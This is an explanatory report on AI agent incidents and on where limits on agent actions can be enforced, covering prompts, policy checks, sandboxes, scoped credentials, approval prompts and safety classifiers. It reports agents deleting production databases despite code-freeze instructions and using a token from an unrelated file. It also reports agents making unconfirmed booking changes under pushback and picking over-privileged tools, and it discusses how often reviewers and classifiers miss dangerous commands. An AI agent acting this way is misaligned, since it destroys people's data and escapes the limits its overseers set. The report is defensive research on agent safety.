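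Kiro could do this because AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of their operators and gave them the same permissions. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer's permissions were "broader than expected". AWS normally required a second person to approve such a change, but in this case the engineer needed no approval.

Amazon responded publicly, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 geographic regions, and no customer had asked about it. Amazon also called it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", because any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It pointed out that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

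The two accounts of the December event hardly conflict. In its statement, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and the newspaper agrees that Kiro had an operator's full permissions. Amazon is right that the misconfigured role would have let a person do the same damage. But the role only made the deletion possible, and an engineer with the same role might well have chosen a smaller repair. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures for mistakes made with or without them.

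The accounts conflict more over a second event. Several employees told the newspaper that another Amazon coding tool had played a part in a separate outage, and one called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but it had also said that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Something may have failed, but in a system that customers never use.

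Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for production access and added staff training. The Decoder finds these measures hard to reconcile with simple user error, but that inference is weak because a second reviewer catches engineers' mistakes as well as agents'. The measures show that Amazon could have required the review earlier. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) adds that management had set a goal for 80% of developers to use AI tools weekly and was tracking adoption.

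Amazon built the agent, employed the engineers and owned the system that went down. It blamed the outage on a "user", who was one of its own employees.

### Replit, July 2025

In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform for building software, was working on a customer's coding task during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), the agent reportedly deleted a live production database despite repeated instructions to make no changes. It issued several consequential commands without needing approval for each one.

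In a post cited in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), Replit's chief executive acknowledged that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database". The missing limit was therefore a separation between development work and live data. The freeze was an instruction to the model and did not remove the agent's access to the database.

A 2026 incident involved a similar weakness. OpenClaw, a personal agent, deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta, who had told it to wait for her approval. According to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), she attributed the deletions to the agent losing her instruction when it summarised its conversation history. Her explanation is not established, but it matches the 28 reports of lost instructions that Zhong and colleagues counted.

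### Two allegations from autumn 2026

On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*, which was due to start on 22 November. Its unnamed sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server holding the edited episodes. Landymore (2026) relays the allegation in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*. It includes no details of the agent's task, the command it ran or the product used.

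The broadcaster, TV4, at first confirmed only a "technical breakdown". Its programme director then denied that an agent had acted independently and said that the big problem was the producers' failed backup. Landymore observed that this did not rule out AI. Five days after the first report, Priestley (2026) reported in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that TV4's investigation had found human error and no AI involvement. The raw footage survived, but the producers have to edit the season again, and the premiere has moved to 2027.

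The TV4 case probably wasn't an AI incident, because the only evidence for an agent is an anonymous claim that the broadcaster has denied. However, TV4 investigated its own programme, and an outside inquiry would carry more weight. On the first day, the headline of Örn's *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (2026) presented the deletion by an AI agent as fact, while Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) presented it as a question.

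The other allegation came from a developer who wrote on Reddit in September that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* uses "allegedly" in its headline but then says that this is "exactly what Claude Code just did". This allegation is even harder to check because the post has since disappeared. Without it or a log, nobody can establish which permission the agent had or whether the deletion happened.

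### How common are such cases?

Kumar and colleagues built one of the few public datasets devoted to agents. They searched incident databases, security advisories, press reports and other sources and, after merging duplicates, had 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Most of these concern attacks, vulnerabilities or demonstrations by researchers. Ninety-two of the events involved no attacker, and 87 of those caused real harm.

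The 92 still include robots and other machines that don't use generative AI. In 38 of them, a generative system took the harmful action itself and there was no attacker, and 34 of those failures involved real harm. These 38 records are the most similar to the Replit case.

The count of 34 can't be converted into a failure rate, so it is grounds for neither reassurance nor alarm. A rate would require the number of all failures and the number of tasks that agents carried out, and nobody has published either figure. Kumar and colleagues state that none of their counts estimates how often agents fail, and they disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. Cyera, another security vendor in this market, advertises a count of 188 cases without attackers in its *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, which is useful at best for finding cases.

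The registry also lacks information that matters for assigning responsibility. All 487 records list the agent's tool access as "unknown", and 390 have no information on whether a control worked. Public reports usually describe what the agent destroyed but not the permission that let it do so.

Zhong and colleagues come closer to identifying causes, because they classified each of their 290 reports by which part of the arrangement had contributed to the problem. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 involve confirmed harm, and the rest describe possible attacks or flaws.

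| Part | Reports in which it contributed | Most common problem |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | It took an action that the user had not intended (130) |
| Harness | 218 | Its guardrails failed or did not cover the action (147) |
| User | 105 | The user had switched on automatic approval (80) |

The counts add up to 491, so the average report involved 1.7 of the three parts. One Cursor user, for example, switched off delete protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The model, the setting and the person who changed it all contributed. Among losses where recoverability was reported, 40% were at least partly permanent. An AI agent did much of the labelling, which the researchers checked and refined, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain. The scheme has no category for a tool owner such as Railway, because the study covers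 files on the user's own machine.

All these collections include only what somebody chose to publish. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) examined three general incident databases built from news reports, and cautions that such data is not a complete count of the problems organisations fix privately. Complaints on software forums have the same weakness. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), which analyses 30 episodes from public issue reports, warns that they can't show how common a problem is, and that most end with a workaround.

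The two Railway deletions show how strong this selection can be. Both customers lost production data through the same API command within two weeks, one through an AI agent and the other through a person's action. Crane's post about the agent drew more than 6.8 million views, while the other customer's post got one reply on a support forum. A count based on news coverage would therefore miss the second deletion. Companies may also keep quiet about incidents involving agents. The Kiro interruption became public about two months later, when employees spoke to a newspaper.

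Entries can also preserve early mistakes. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a public incident monitor, states that the agent deleted all backups, although Railway later restored the data from a backup. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* (2026) records the recovery. It lists Cursor and Anthropic as developers of the system and PocketOS as both its deployer and a victim. It does not list Railway, the company that changed its product, in any of these roles, and includes Railway's API only among the AI systems involved.

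### Pointing to somebody else's control

In the disputes between companies, each speaker named a real weakness, and it was usually one that somebody else could have fixed.

| Who spoke | What they pointed to | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS's founder | Guardrails against destructive commands | Cursor |
| PocketOS's founder | Confirmation, token scopes and backups | Railway |
| Railway's chief executive | An agent holding a fully permissioned token | PocketOS |
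| Amazon | An engineer's misconfigured role | Amazon, which called it user error |
| TV4's programme director | A backup that did not work | Mastiff |

These explanations can all be true. A token confined to staging, a 48-hour delay or a guardrail in Cursor that recognised the command would have saved PocketOS's database, so each company could correctly say that the loss would not have happened if another had done better. Replit is the exception among these cases, because its chief executive acknowledged that the company's own agent had deleted the data.

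The speakers said less about the controls they held themselves. PocketOS could have kept a recent copy of its database with another company. In sungkhum's thread on Railway's forum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one participant remarked that customers would be fine as long as they didn't leave a production key in a random file. Crane answers that criticism by saying he didn't know what the key could do, and Railway has accepted that its design made the mistake easy.

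Although Railway had described the agent as the customer's, it added a delay to its own API. A change by PocketOS would have protected only PocketOS, but the delay now protects every Railway customer, whether the command comes from an agent, a script or a person.

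## Where should the limits on an agent's actions be enforced?

An execution boundary is an enforced limit on what an agent's tool calls can reach or change, regardless of what the model outputs. PocketOS's agent had instructions not to run destructive commands, but no execution boundary protected the production database, because the token the agent found was valid for the whole account. The table lists the places where a limit can be enforced, from the weakest guarantee to the strongest.

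| Place of the limit | Information available there | What it can't stop | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | The whole conversation | Any call that the model makes anyway | The application builder, and the model developer through training |
| The tool's argument schema | The names, types and allowed values of the arguments | A well-formed call that is wrong | Whoever writes the tool |
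| A policy check between agent and tool | The call, the user's identity, earlier calls and business records | Calls that don't pass through it, and harm done in the agent's replies | The application builder or the deploying organisation, often on a platform's software |
| The runtime's file and network restrictions | File paths, programs and network addresses | Misuse of a permitted destination | Whoever runs the machine |
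| The affected system's own rules | The credential, the request and the system's own data | A permitted request that nobody wanted | The tool owner |

Limits lower in the table depend less on the model and on other companies' software. Railway's 48-hour delay, for example, now applies to every volume deletion that reaches its API. But less information about the agent's task is available at those levels. Nothing in the request that reached Railway indicated that the agent was supposed to be working in a staging environment. A rule about the purpose of an action therefore usually has to be enforced higher up than a rule about the action itself.

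### Reach, blast radius and completed effect

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) defines three measures of what an agent could do. The reachable surface is every system and piece of data the agent can access, every action it could take there, and every place it could send information. The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible with all enforced controls in place. The maximum completed effect is the most serious outcome the agent can produce before another person or system has to make an independent decision.

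Suppose the retailer has 20,000 orders from the past year, worth £60 on average, and the assistant's credentials can refund any of them. The reachable surface then includes £1.2 million in refunds and the customers' names and addresses. If the agency's code refuses refunds on orders that don't belong to the person in the conversation, the blast radius of one conversation shrinks to that customer's orders, even though the credentials haven't changed. If an employee also has to approve any refund above £100, the assistant can't complete a larger one alone. Its maximum completed effect is still more than £100 unless something limits the number of refunds, because it could issue a hundred refunds of £100 without approval.

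For an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies, OpenAI advises limiting both what the agent can read and what it can send, because having a person approve each reply doesn't remove the agent's access to sensitive records or prevent disclosure by another permitted route.

In another of OpenAI's examples, an agent that processes invoices notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor and the amount may be within the rules, and the payment system accepts the agent's credential, so every component permits the payment. But nobody authorised the company to enter into a new contract. An employee would probably recognise the renewal as a new commitment and ask a manager. Conventional software would stop because its rules don't cover renewals. An agent may make the payment because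 it infers that the renewal helps with its task.

Access to a tool is therefore not permission for every use of it. OpenAI's remedy is to limit the agent's authority to its task, so that it can pay routine invoices but needs separate approval for a new commitment. A developer could do this by replacing a general payment tool, which accepts any payee and amount, with one that accepts only the number of an invoice that the finance department has already approved. The agent could then pay those invoices but could not request the renewal.

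### Rules in the prompt

Instructions are the easiest limit to set, and they can cover anything the agency can put into words. They also have a large effect. In tests designed to provoke violations, *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) found that an agent made forbidden calls in more than 98% of episodes when it had not received the policy. With the policy in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 5 made them in 13% to 15% of episodes.

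Prompts enforce some rules more reliably than others. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) gave four mid-sized open models a bank's operations manual and 156 simulated customer cases. The models almost never broke rules about the order of steps, such as checking a customer's identity before disclosing a balance. They did much worse on rules that require date arithmetic, and correctly handled only 67% to 71% of cases involving the 14-day window for withdrawing from a credit agreement. Adding a second copy of the model to review each action cut the overall violation rate from 9.6% to 6.4%, but it didn't help with the withdrawal window, plausibly because the reviewer made the same mistake. Ordinary code can count fourteen days correctly every time, so it should enforce rules like this one.

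A model may interpret a rule correctly and still break it when a customer objects. In *Concordat*, Sikaroudi (2026) compared stating a rule in the prompt with enforcing it in software, using 50 simulated airline tasks. The airline's policy required an explicit "yes" from the customer before any change to a booking. One agent had this policy in its prompt and could always use all the tools. For the other agent, software also withheld the tools that change bookings until the customer's latest message contained a yes.

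Another language model played the customers. When the customers were cooperative, neither agent broke the rule. Sikaroudi then had them respond to the agent's first request for confirmation by telling it to stop asking and get on with it. They would say yes only if it asked again.

| Model | Runs with an unconfirmed change, rule in prompt only | Runs with an unconfirmed change, rule also in software |
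|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 29 of 128 | 0 of 128 |
| gpt-4.1 | 13 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

In one of the gpt-4.1 runs, a customer wanted to downgrade a family's flights. After the pushback, the prompted agent booked a new reservation that nobody had asked for.

The zeros are less informative than they look, because the same test for a "yes" both unlocked the tools and scored the runs. The useful findings are how often the prompted agent gave way and how little the software rule affected task success, where it had no significant effect. Searching for the word "yes" is a crude test of consent, since it would accept "yes, but not that one", and Sikaroudi recommends a button instead for real use. The experiment covers one kind of work and two models, neither of them among the strongest.

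*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) explains that a prompt changes how probable an action is but does not block the action if the model proposes it. The agency also has only partial control over the prompt's effect, because the model developer's training affects how reliably the model follows instructions, and the harness may drop an instruction when it shortens a long conversation.

### The argument schema

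A tool's schema limits what a call can express. If the refund tool has no field for a bank account, the model can't redirect the money to a new one. If the email tool takes only an order number and a template name, the model can't use it to write to a stranger. The agency designs the schemas of its own tools, and the payment company designs those on its MCP server.

A schema check is easy to build and makes no mistakes about a call's form, but most wrong calls are well-formed. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a guard that compares every proposed call with a formal policy, and tested it with five Qwen models on simulated customer service. Of the 1,702 calls that the guard stopped, 551 were invalid, for example because they named an unknown tool or contained a malformed argument. Nearly all of these came from telecoms agents trying to use tools that belonged to the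 customer's own device. Most of the others were well-formed but acted on something the customer didn't own, lacked the customer's confirmation, came before a required step or broke an outright prohibition.

### A policy check between agent and tool

A policy check can stop such calls because it can compare them with business records and earlier events. Plain access control can only allow or forbid a type of action, so it can't enforce a rule such as "refund only after looking up the order", which depends on previous steps. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* concludes that such rules need a check while the agent is running. Every call must pass through that check, because an agent that consults the policy voluntarily can also skip it.

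Sankar and colleagues' guard takes its facts from the company's database and a log of earlier events. If a document the agent reads contains a note that the customer has already approved a payment, the guard ignores the note and looks for a recorded approval of that exact payment.

Platforms now sell this kind of check. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that evaluates each tool request against the customer's rules. The customer's security or compliance staff can write the rules in ordinary language without changing the agent's code, and the service converts them into a formal policy language. AWS says that once a policy is in place, the gateway blocks every request that no rule allows. It checks only the tool traffic that goes through it. AWS runs the check, and the customer decides what it permits and which tools it covers.

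Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, tested such a check on simulated airline tasks with an open model of 26 billion parameters. The share of calls that broke the policy, among those that changed something, was 66.3% with the policy only in the prompt and 2.6% with the check in place. The first figure depends on a strict reading of the rule about customer confirmation, and on a looser reading it is 36.8%.

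However, the rules can be wrong. Yu and colleagues had a language model extract candidate rules from the written policies, and only 10 of the 79 airline candidates survived automatic checks and a vote over repeated extractions. One extracted rule required the agent to authenticate the user before any action. An employee would have understood what this meant, but software enforces the rule as written. It therefore blocked the two look-up tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have started.

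A check on tool calls also doesn't cover what the agent tells people. The retailer's assistant could promise a customer a refund that the rules forbid without making a tool call, so the check would have nothing to block. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, attacks whose harm lay in the agent's reply still succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel episodes with the guard, compared with 41.0% without it.

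### File and network restrictions

The runtime is the environment where the agent's code runs, such as a laptop, server or sandbox. Its operator can restrict which folders the code may change and which network addresses it may contact. These restrictions are most useful for agents that write programs or run shell commands, because a policy check often can't predict what the programs or commands will do. Sankar and colleagues' guard refused general shell commands because it could not determine their effects.

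The restrictions don't take account of what a request means. If the runtime allows connections to the payment company, it allows them for a refund of £42 or £420. The agency sets these restrictions if the code runs on its own server. If the model provider runs the sandbox, the agency can use only the settings the provider offers. OpenAI warns that a harness doesn't provide isolation by itself, so somebody has to check that the restrictions exist.

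### The affected system's own rules

OpenAI advises placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. The payment company can refuse any refund that exceeds the original payment, no matter which program sends the request or what went wrong earlier. The retailer can't write this rule itself, so it can only choose a payment company that has one and use the settings that company provides.

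The payment company can't stop the error in the kettle example, a refund on order 7741 instead of 7714, because the retailer's credentials cover both orders. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) reports the same type of error in an experiment with a real business application for managing clients.

In a design that uses a software layer called BAL, the application executes every action. Its developers write a typed action contract for each action the model may request, specifying the inputs, the permission the user needs, the validation rules and the function that does the work. The model receives only the actions that the logged-in user is allowed to perform, and it can propose one of them. BAL then checks the permission again, validates the inputs and, for workflows with several steps, waits for the user's approval. Finally, the application runs its own function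 with the same backend checks that apply to its other users. If the model requests an update to "John" and three clients have that name, the contract returns all three and the user has to choose.

Sohail and Haider ran 25 tasks, most of them designed to provoke mistakes, with the small OpenAI model GPT-4o-mini.

| | All of BAL's checks on | Permission filter, validation and approval off |
|---|---|---|
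| Tasks completed | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Unsafe changes | 0 | 2 |
| Time per routine action | About 6.0 seconds | About 4.5 seconds |

With BAL's checks off, the application's backend still rejected all three requests that the user had no permission to make. Two unsafe changes, both to the wrong client's records, passed every remaining check because the user was allowed to change those records and the data had the right form.

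The agent also finished more tasks with the checks on, partly because BAL's error messages were specific. When a request to create a client lacked an email address and a phone number, BAL listed the missing fields and the agent asked the user for them. Without BAL, the agent received only a general failure message and guessed until its third attempt succeeded.

The study was small, covering one application with one run per task in each condition. Sohail and Haider switched off all three checks together, so the results don't show how much each contributed. The check for ambiguous names worked in only three of four cases. The contracts can also contain mistakes, and one with missing default values caused five failed updates in a row before the developers corrected it. Permission to edit client records covers the wrong client as well as the right one, so the finding about wrong records follows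 from how permissions work and is more convincing than the completion rates.

### Credentials for a single task

A narrower credential can close part of that gap. OpenAI advises against giving agents long-lived or shared passwords and keys. When a task begins, the company's systems create a token that records the task's purpose, who started it and which agent is carrying it out. The harness exchanges this token for a short-lived credential that works for one resource and one kind of action.

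In the cracked kettle example, the assistant might receive a credential that is valid for ten minutes and only for refunds on order 7714. If the model then requested a refund on order 7741, the payment company would refuse it, even without knowing what either order contained. This works only if the payment company offers credentials this specific. Ordinary code must also request the credential, using the number of the order under discussion, because the model could get that number wrong too.

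It matters when an agent's credentials expire, because stopping the agent doesn't cancel them. OpenAI points out that a token already issued to another service may remain valid after the task ends, and that revoking a credential doesn't halt work already under way. A company therefore has to be able to both stop the work and revoke the credentials.

There is some evidence that models take more power than they need. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which models often chose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would have been enough, and did so more often after a temporary failure. PocketOS's agent likewise used a token from an unrelated file after running into a credential problem.

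*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) estimated how much access task-level limits would remove, using an invented company with six departments and 15 types of permission of varying risk. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted access it would have had with every permission. Further limiting it to the permissions a small language model predicted each task would require raised the reduction to 84.4%.

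The second figure makes the method look better than it is, because it counts permissions that the model withheld by mistake. In 21% of tasks, the agent lacked at least one permission it needed. Noyan had decided in advance that a system should enforce its decisions only if this rate was no higher than 10%, so by that standard the method isn't ready.

### Tools that are unsafe together

A company can review every tool carefully and still create a dangerous agent by combining them. Reading customer records and sending email are both normal functions, but an agent that can do both can leak the records. The danger is greater if the agent also reads text from strangers. Willison calls this combination of three abilities the "lethal trifecta".

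The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, discusses a proposal to forbid any agent from having all three. The retailer's assistant has all three, and it can hardly do its job without reading customers' messages. But the agency can limit the email tool to the address on the order under discussion and the look-up tool to that customer's orders. An attacker who sends a message could then learn very little that they don't already know.

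CaMeL, a research design that the Frontier Model Forum also describes, handles combinations more generally. It turns the user's command into a program and tracks where each piece of data came from, so that untrusted text can't change which actions the program takes. Yu and colleagues report that CaMeL lowered task success by 3 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model.

Combinations of actions can also cause leaks when no attacker is involved. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asks an agent to copy a settings file from one project to another and later to publish the new project on the code-sharing site GitHub. If the file contains a secret access key, the agent publishes the key. The researchers, at Brown University, saw Claude Haiku 4.5 do this. A fixed rule can't distinguish this case from a harmless one, because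 copying settings and publishing code are both normal, and the leak depends on whether this particular file contains a secret.

Their design divides the work between the tool's developer and the application:

1. A program analyses the tool's code in advance and lists its possible effects, such as writing files or sending data over the network. This can reveal effects that the tool's description omits.
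2. The tool's developer wraps each of these effects in a small sandbox, which accepts new restrictions with every call. The analysis verifies that no effect lacks one.
3. When the model requests a call, the application compares the tool's list of effects with the user's policy. It then refuses the call or sends it with restrictions for that occasion, for example that the publishing command may not read the settings file.

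Adam and colleagues compared this design with simpler protections in three scenarios, each with a harmless version and a harmful one. The full design made the right decision in all six cases. Code analysis alone was right in five. Its one error was blocking a legitimate change to a file because it couldn't determine which file the tool would write to. A single fixed sandbox around all the tools was right in three, the same number as with no protection.

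The designers demonstrated the system on six cases they chose themselves, so the results can't support an error rate. The prototype analyses only tools written in Rust, and the analysis would be harder in Python or JavaScript, which many tool servers use. The design also needs a policy that already distinguishes sensitive files from harmless ones. A company can't adopt it without its suppliers' help, because tool developers have to add the sandboxes and there has to be a way to prove that a remote server is running the code that the program analysed.

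### What tight limits cost

Limits can make an agent less useful, and frustrated staff may turn to tools that the company hasn't approved. OpenAI also warns of this but gives no figures on how often it happens. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should judge such controls by the requests they wrongly refuse and the burden they place on users, as well as by the attacks they prevent. Several of the experiments measured how many tasks agents completed with and without a limit.

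| Limit | Type of task | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's "yes" before changes, Claude Haiku 5.5 (Sikaroudi) | Airline, with pushback | 87.5% | 82.0% |
| The same, gpt-4.1 (Sikaroudi) | Airline, with pushback | 40% | 44% |
| Formal policy, refusals explained (Sankar and colleagues) | Customer service | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| Formal policy, refusals unexplained (Sankar and colleagues) | Customer service | 72.7% | 68.9% |
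| Rules derived from a written policy (Yu and colleagues) | Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Rules that a model writes for each task (Yu and colleagues, testing a system called Progent) | Banking | 79.2% | 62.5% |
| No changes of any kind (Sankar and colleagues) | Seven types of application | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The losses from specific rules are mostly small. Chance could explain both of Sikaroudi's results, the loss under the formal policy with explained refusals, and the loss under Yu and colleagues' own rules, which they tested on only 16 banking tasks. Explaining refusals probably helps. When Sankar and colleagues' guard returned the rule that a call had broken and a hint, agents made 719 blocked calls instead of 983, because they repeated the same mistake less often.

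The last row supports the objection. An agent that may not change anything cannot do work that consists of changes, such as issuing refunds. The same limit made almost no difference in telecoms (75.1% against 75.3%), where the legitimate tasks rarely required a change.

In Sikaroudi's test with Claude Haiku 5.5, the prompted agent completed 13 runs that the restricted agent failed. In 11 of them, the restricted agent transferred the customer to a human after repeated refusals, while the prompted agent made the change without the required confirmation. An airline that wants its policy followed would not count those 11 runs as successes for the prompted agent.

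Limits can also raise the success rate, as they did for Sohail and Haider. Yu and colleagues report a similar gain from four hand-written checks, which raised GPT-4o-mini's success on airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) attributes this gain to preventing forbidden changes that would have made a task impossible to finish. A weak model that makes many such errors has more to gain than a strong one.

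A retailer can test rules on recorded conversations to find much of the disruption they would cause before customers experience it. Yu and colleagues did this with conversations from an agent without limits, counting how many calls from successful tasks each rule would have refused. In their development domain, one rule would have refused 95.9% of such calls to the tool it governed. The test needed no language model or live customers.

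## When should an agent ask a person, and when should it stop?

Enforced limits work for calls that somebody can describe as wrong in advance. Rules are harder to write for questions like whether a photograph of a dented pan is convincing, or whether a regular customer deserves a refund two days after the deadline, and a person may have to decide. People can review only so many requests, so the agency has to choose which calls to show them. It also has to decide when the agent should stop altogether, because there may be nobody watching when something goes wrong.

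### Approving calls, plans or exceptions

In the most direct design, the harness waits for a person to approve each call that changes something. A person can instead approve a whole plan. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the agent lists its intended steps, and the user can edit or approve them before anything happens. Anthropic introduced this mode because users sometimes tuned out repeated prompts. With approval by exception, software lets most calls through and refers only unusual ones to a person. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project under the standards body OASIS, rates autonomy from 0 to 5. It puts agents whose plans a person approves at level 2 and agents that involve a person only for exceptions at level 4.

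Suppose again that the model transposes two digits and requests a refund on order 7741 instead of 7714. An employee who approves each call could catch the error if the approval prompt shows whose order it is. The error would get past an employee who approved only a plan to look up the order, refund the kettle and email the customer, because the plan was correct and the wrong number appeared later. Approval by exception would help only if some rule flagged the refund as unusual, and £42 is well below the £100 threshold in the earlier example.

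Approval of each call therefore looks safest, but only if the employee reads the prompts.

### How carefully people read the prompts

Claude Code originally asked users before running most commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. The high rate doesn't prove that users were careless, since most of the commands were probably harmless. Users' settings are more revealing. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed the permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

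Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, here a second model that judges each call before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

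The testers weren't risking their own code, so they may have been less careful than an engineer working on a live system. Anthropic also had a reason to welcome the result, because it was about to make the classifier the default. But the gap is very large, and the decline over a session is what you would expect if people had stopped reading.

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some who reject a plan probably want the work done differently, so the 39% doesn't measure how well people spot danger, but it does suggest that they read the plans.

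One remedy for approval fatigue is to ask less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that a sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use, because commands that stayed within the sandbox's limits on files and network connections no longer needed approval.

In what Anthropic calls auto mode, the classifier replaces the human approver for most of the remaining calls. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness withholds the agent's explanations because they might persuade the classifier that a dangerous call was fine, and the tool results because an attacker could have planted instructions in them. In Anthropic's first tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls by the company's staff and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The true miss rate could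 be quite different, since 17% of 52 is only about nine actions.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

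Figures from real use are harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Neither figure is the risk of an ordinary session, and people who choose auto mode may do different work. Cursor, which offers a similar classifier, reports that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once, a measure of convenience rather than safety.

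All of this evidence comes from programming, and a refund is easier to understand than a shell command. Still, the evidence favours sending the retailer's staff a few specific requests rather than a stream of them. OpenAI advises showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar tool. An employee can do little with "Allow issue_refund?", but would probably stop at "Refund £42 on order 7741, which belongs to a different customer". Code that can detect this mismatch can also refuse the refund without asking anyone.

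### Questions the agent asks unprompted

A model may also pause when no rule requires it to. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, while users interrupted it only slightly more often. Anthropic trains its models to do this by placing them in ambiguous situations and rewarding them for pausing instead of assuming.

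In 35% of these pauses, Claude offered the user a choice between approaches, and in another 21% it was gathering test results or other diagnostic information. Only 11% were requests for approval or confirmation before acting, so most of the pauses had little to do with danger. Claude classified the reasons, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. An agency that wants a person to approve large refunds can't count on the model to ask, so it needs a rule in its code.

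New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. That can work for a programmer with the agent on screen, but not for a retailer whose assistant talks to customers overnight with no staff watching.

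### Does approving a call make a person responsible?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. The term compares the human operator, who absorbs the blame and protects the technology, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash and protects the passengers.

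Suppose an employee has handled sixty refund requests since the morning, and the next prompt gives only an order number and an amount. She approves the refund, and the log now contains her name. The money would not have moved without her click, so she is part of the cause, but she had no way of knowing that the order belonged to somebody else. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of the dangerous commands got past the reviewer, so an employer that uses this kind of approval as its main safeguard can't be very surprised when it fails.

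People can also use the idea of the crumple zone to excuse too much. Programmers who use coding agents often choose the settings themselves and can read the commands. In many of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the user had switched on automatic approval. Someone who turns off a warning and then loses files has made a decision, and had more control than the employee in the refund example. If approvers never bore responsibility, they would have little reason to read what they approve.

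An approver's responsibility for preventing an error depends on what she could find out and whether she had time to refuse, and somebody else usually determines both. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision by its developer rather than an inevitable result of its capability. An approval step is also a design decision, because the builder decides what the prompt contains and how many prompts one person receives. If the refund prompt omits the customer's name, the agency that designed it failed to prevent the error, and so did the retailer if it accepted the design. CoSAI similarly shifts accountability for the agent's behaviour towards the application developer once people approve plans instead of individual actions.

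### Conditions for ending a run

A stop condition is a rule that ends or pauses the agent's work. Unlike approval, it can apply when nobody is available. The table lists the usual stop conditions, with invented values for the refund assistant.

| Stop condition | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Task finished | The refund is accepted and the email sent | The model may wrongly conclude that it has finished |
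| Limit on turns | 15 model responses | One turn can contain a very expensive call |
| Limit on time | 10 minutes | A request may be on its way when the time runs out |
| Limit on money | £5,000 in refunds | Other runs have limits of their own |
| Repeated identical call | The same refund requested twice | A slightly reworded call no longer counts as identical |
| Refused permission | The payment company rejects the credential | The agent may look for another way in |
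| Unexpected state | An employee has already refunded the item | Somebody has to define what is expected |

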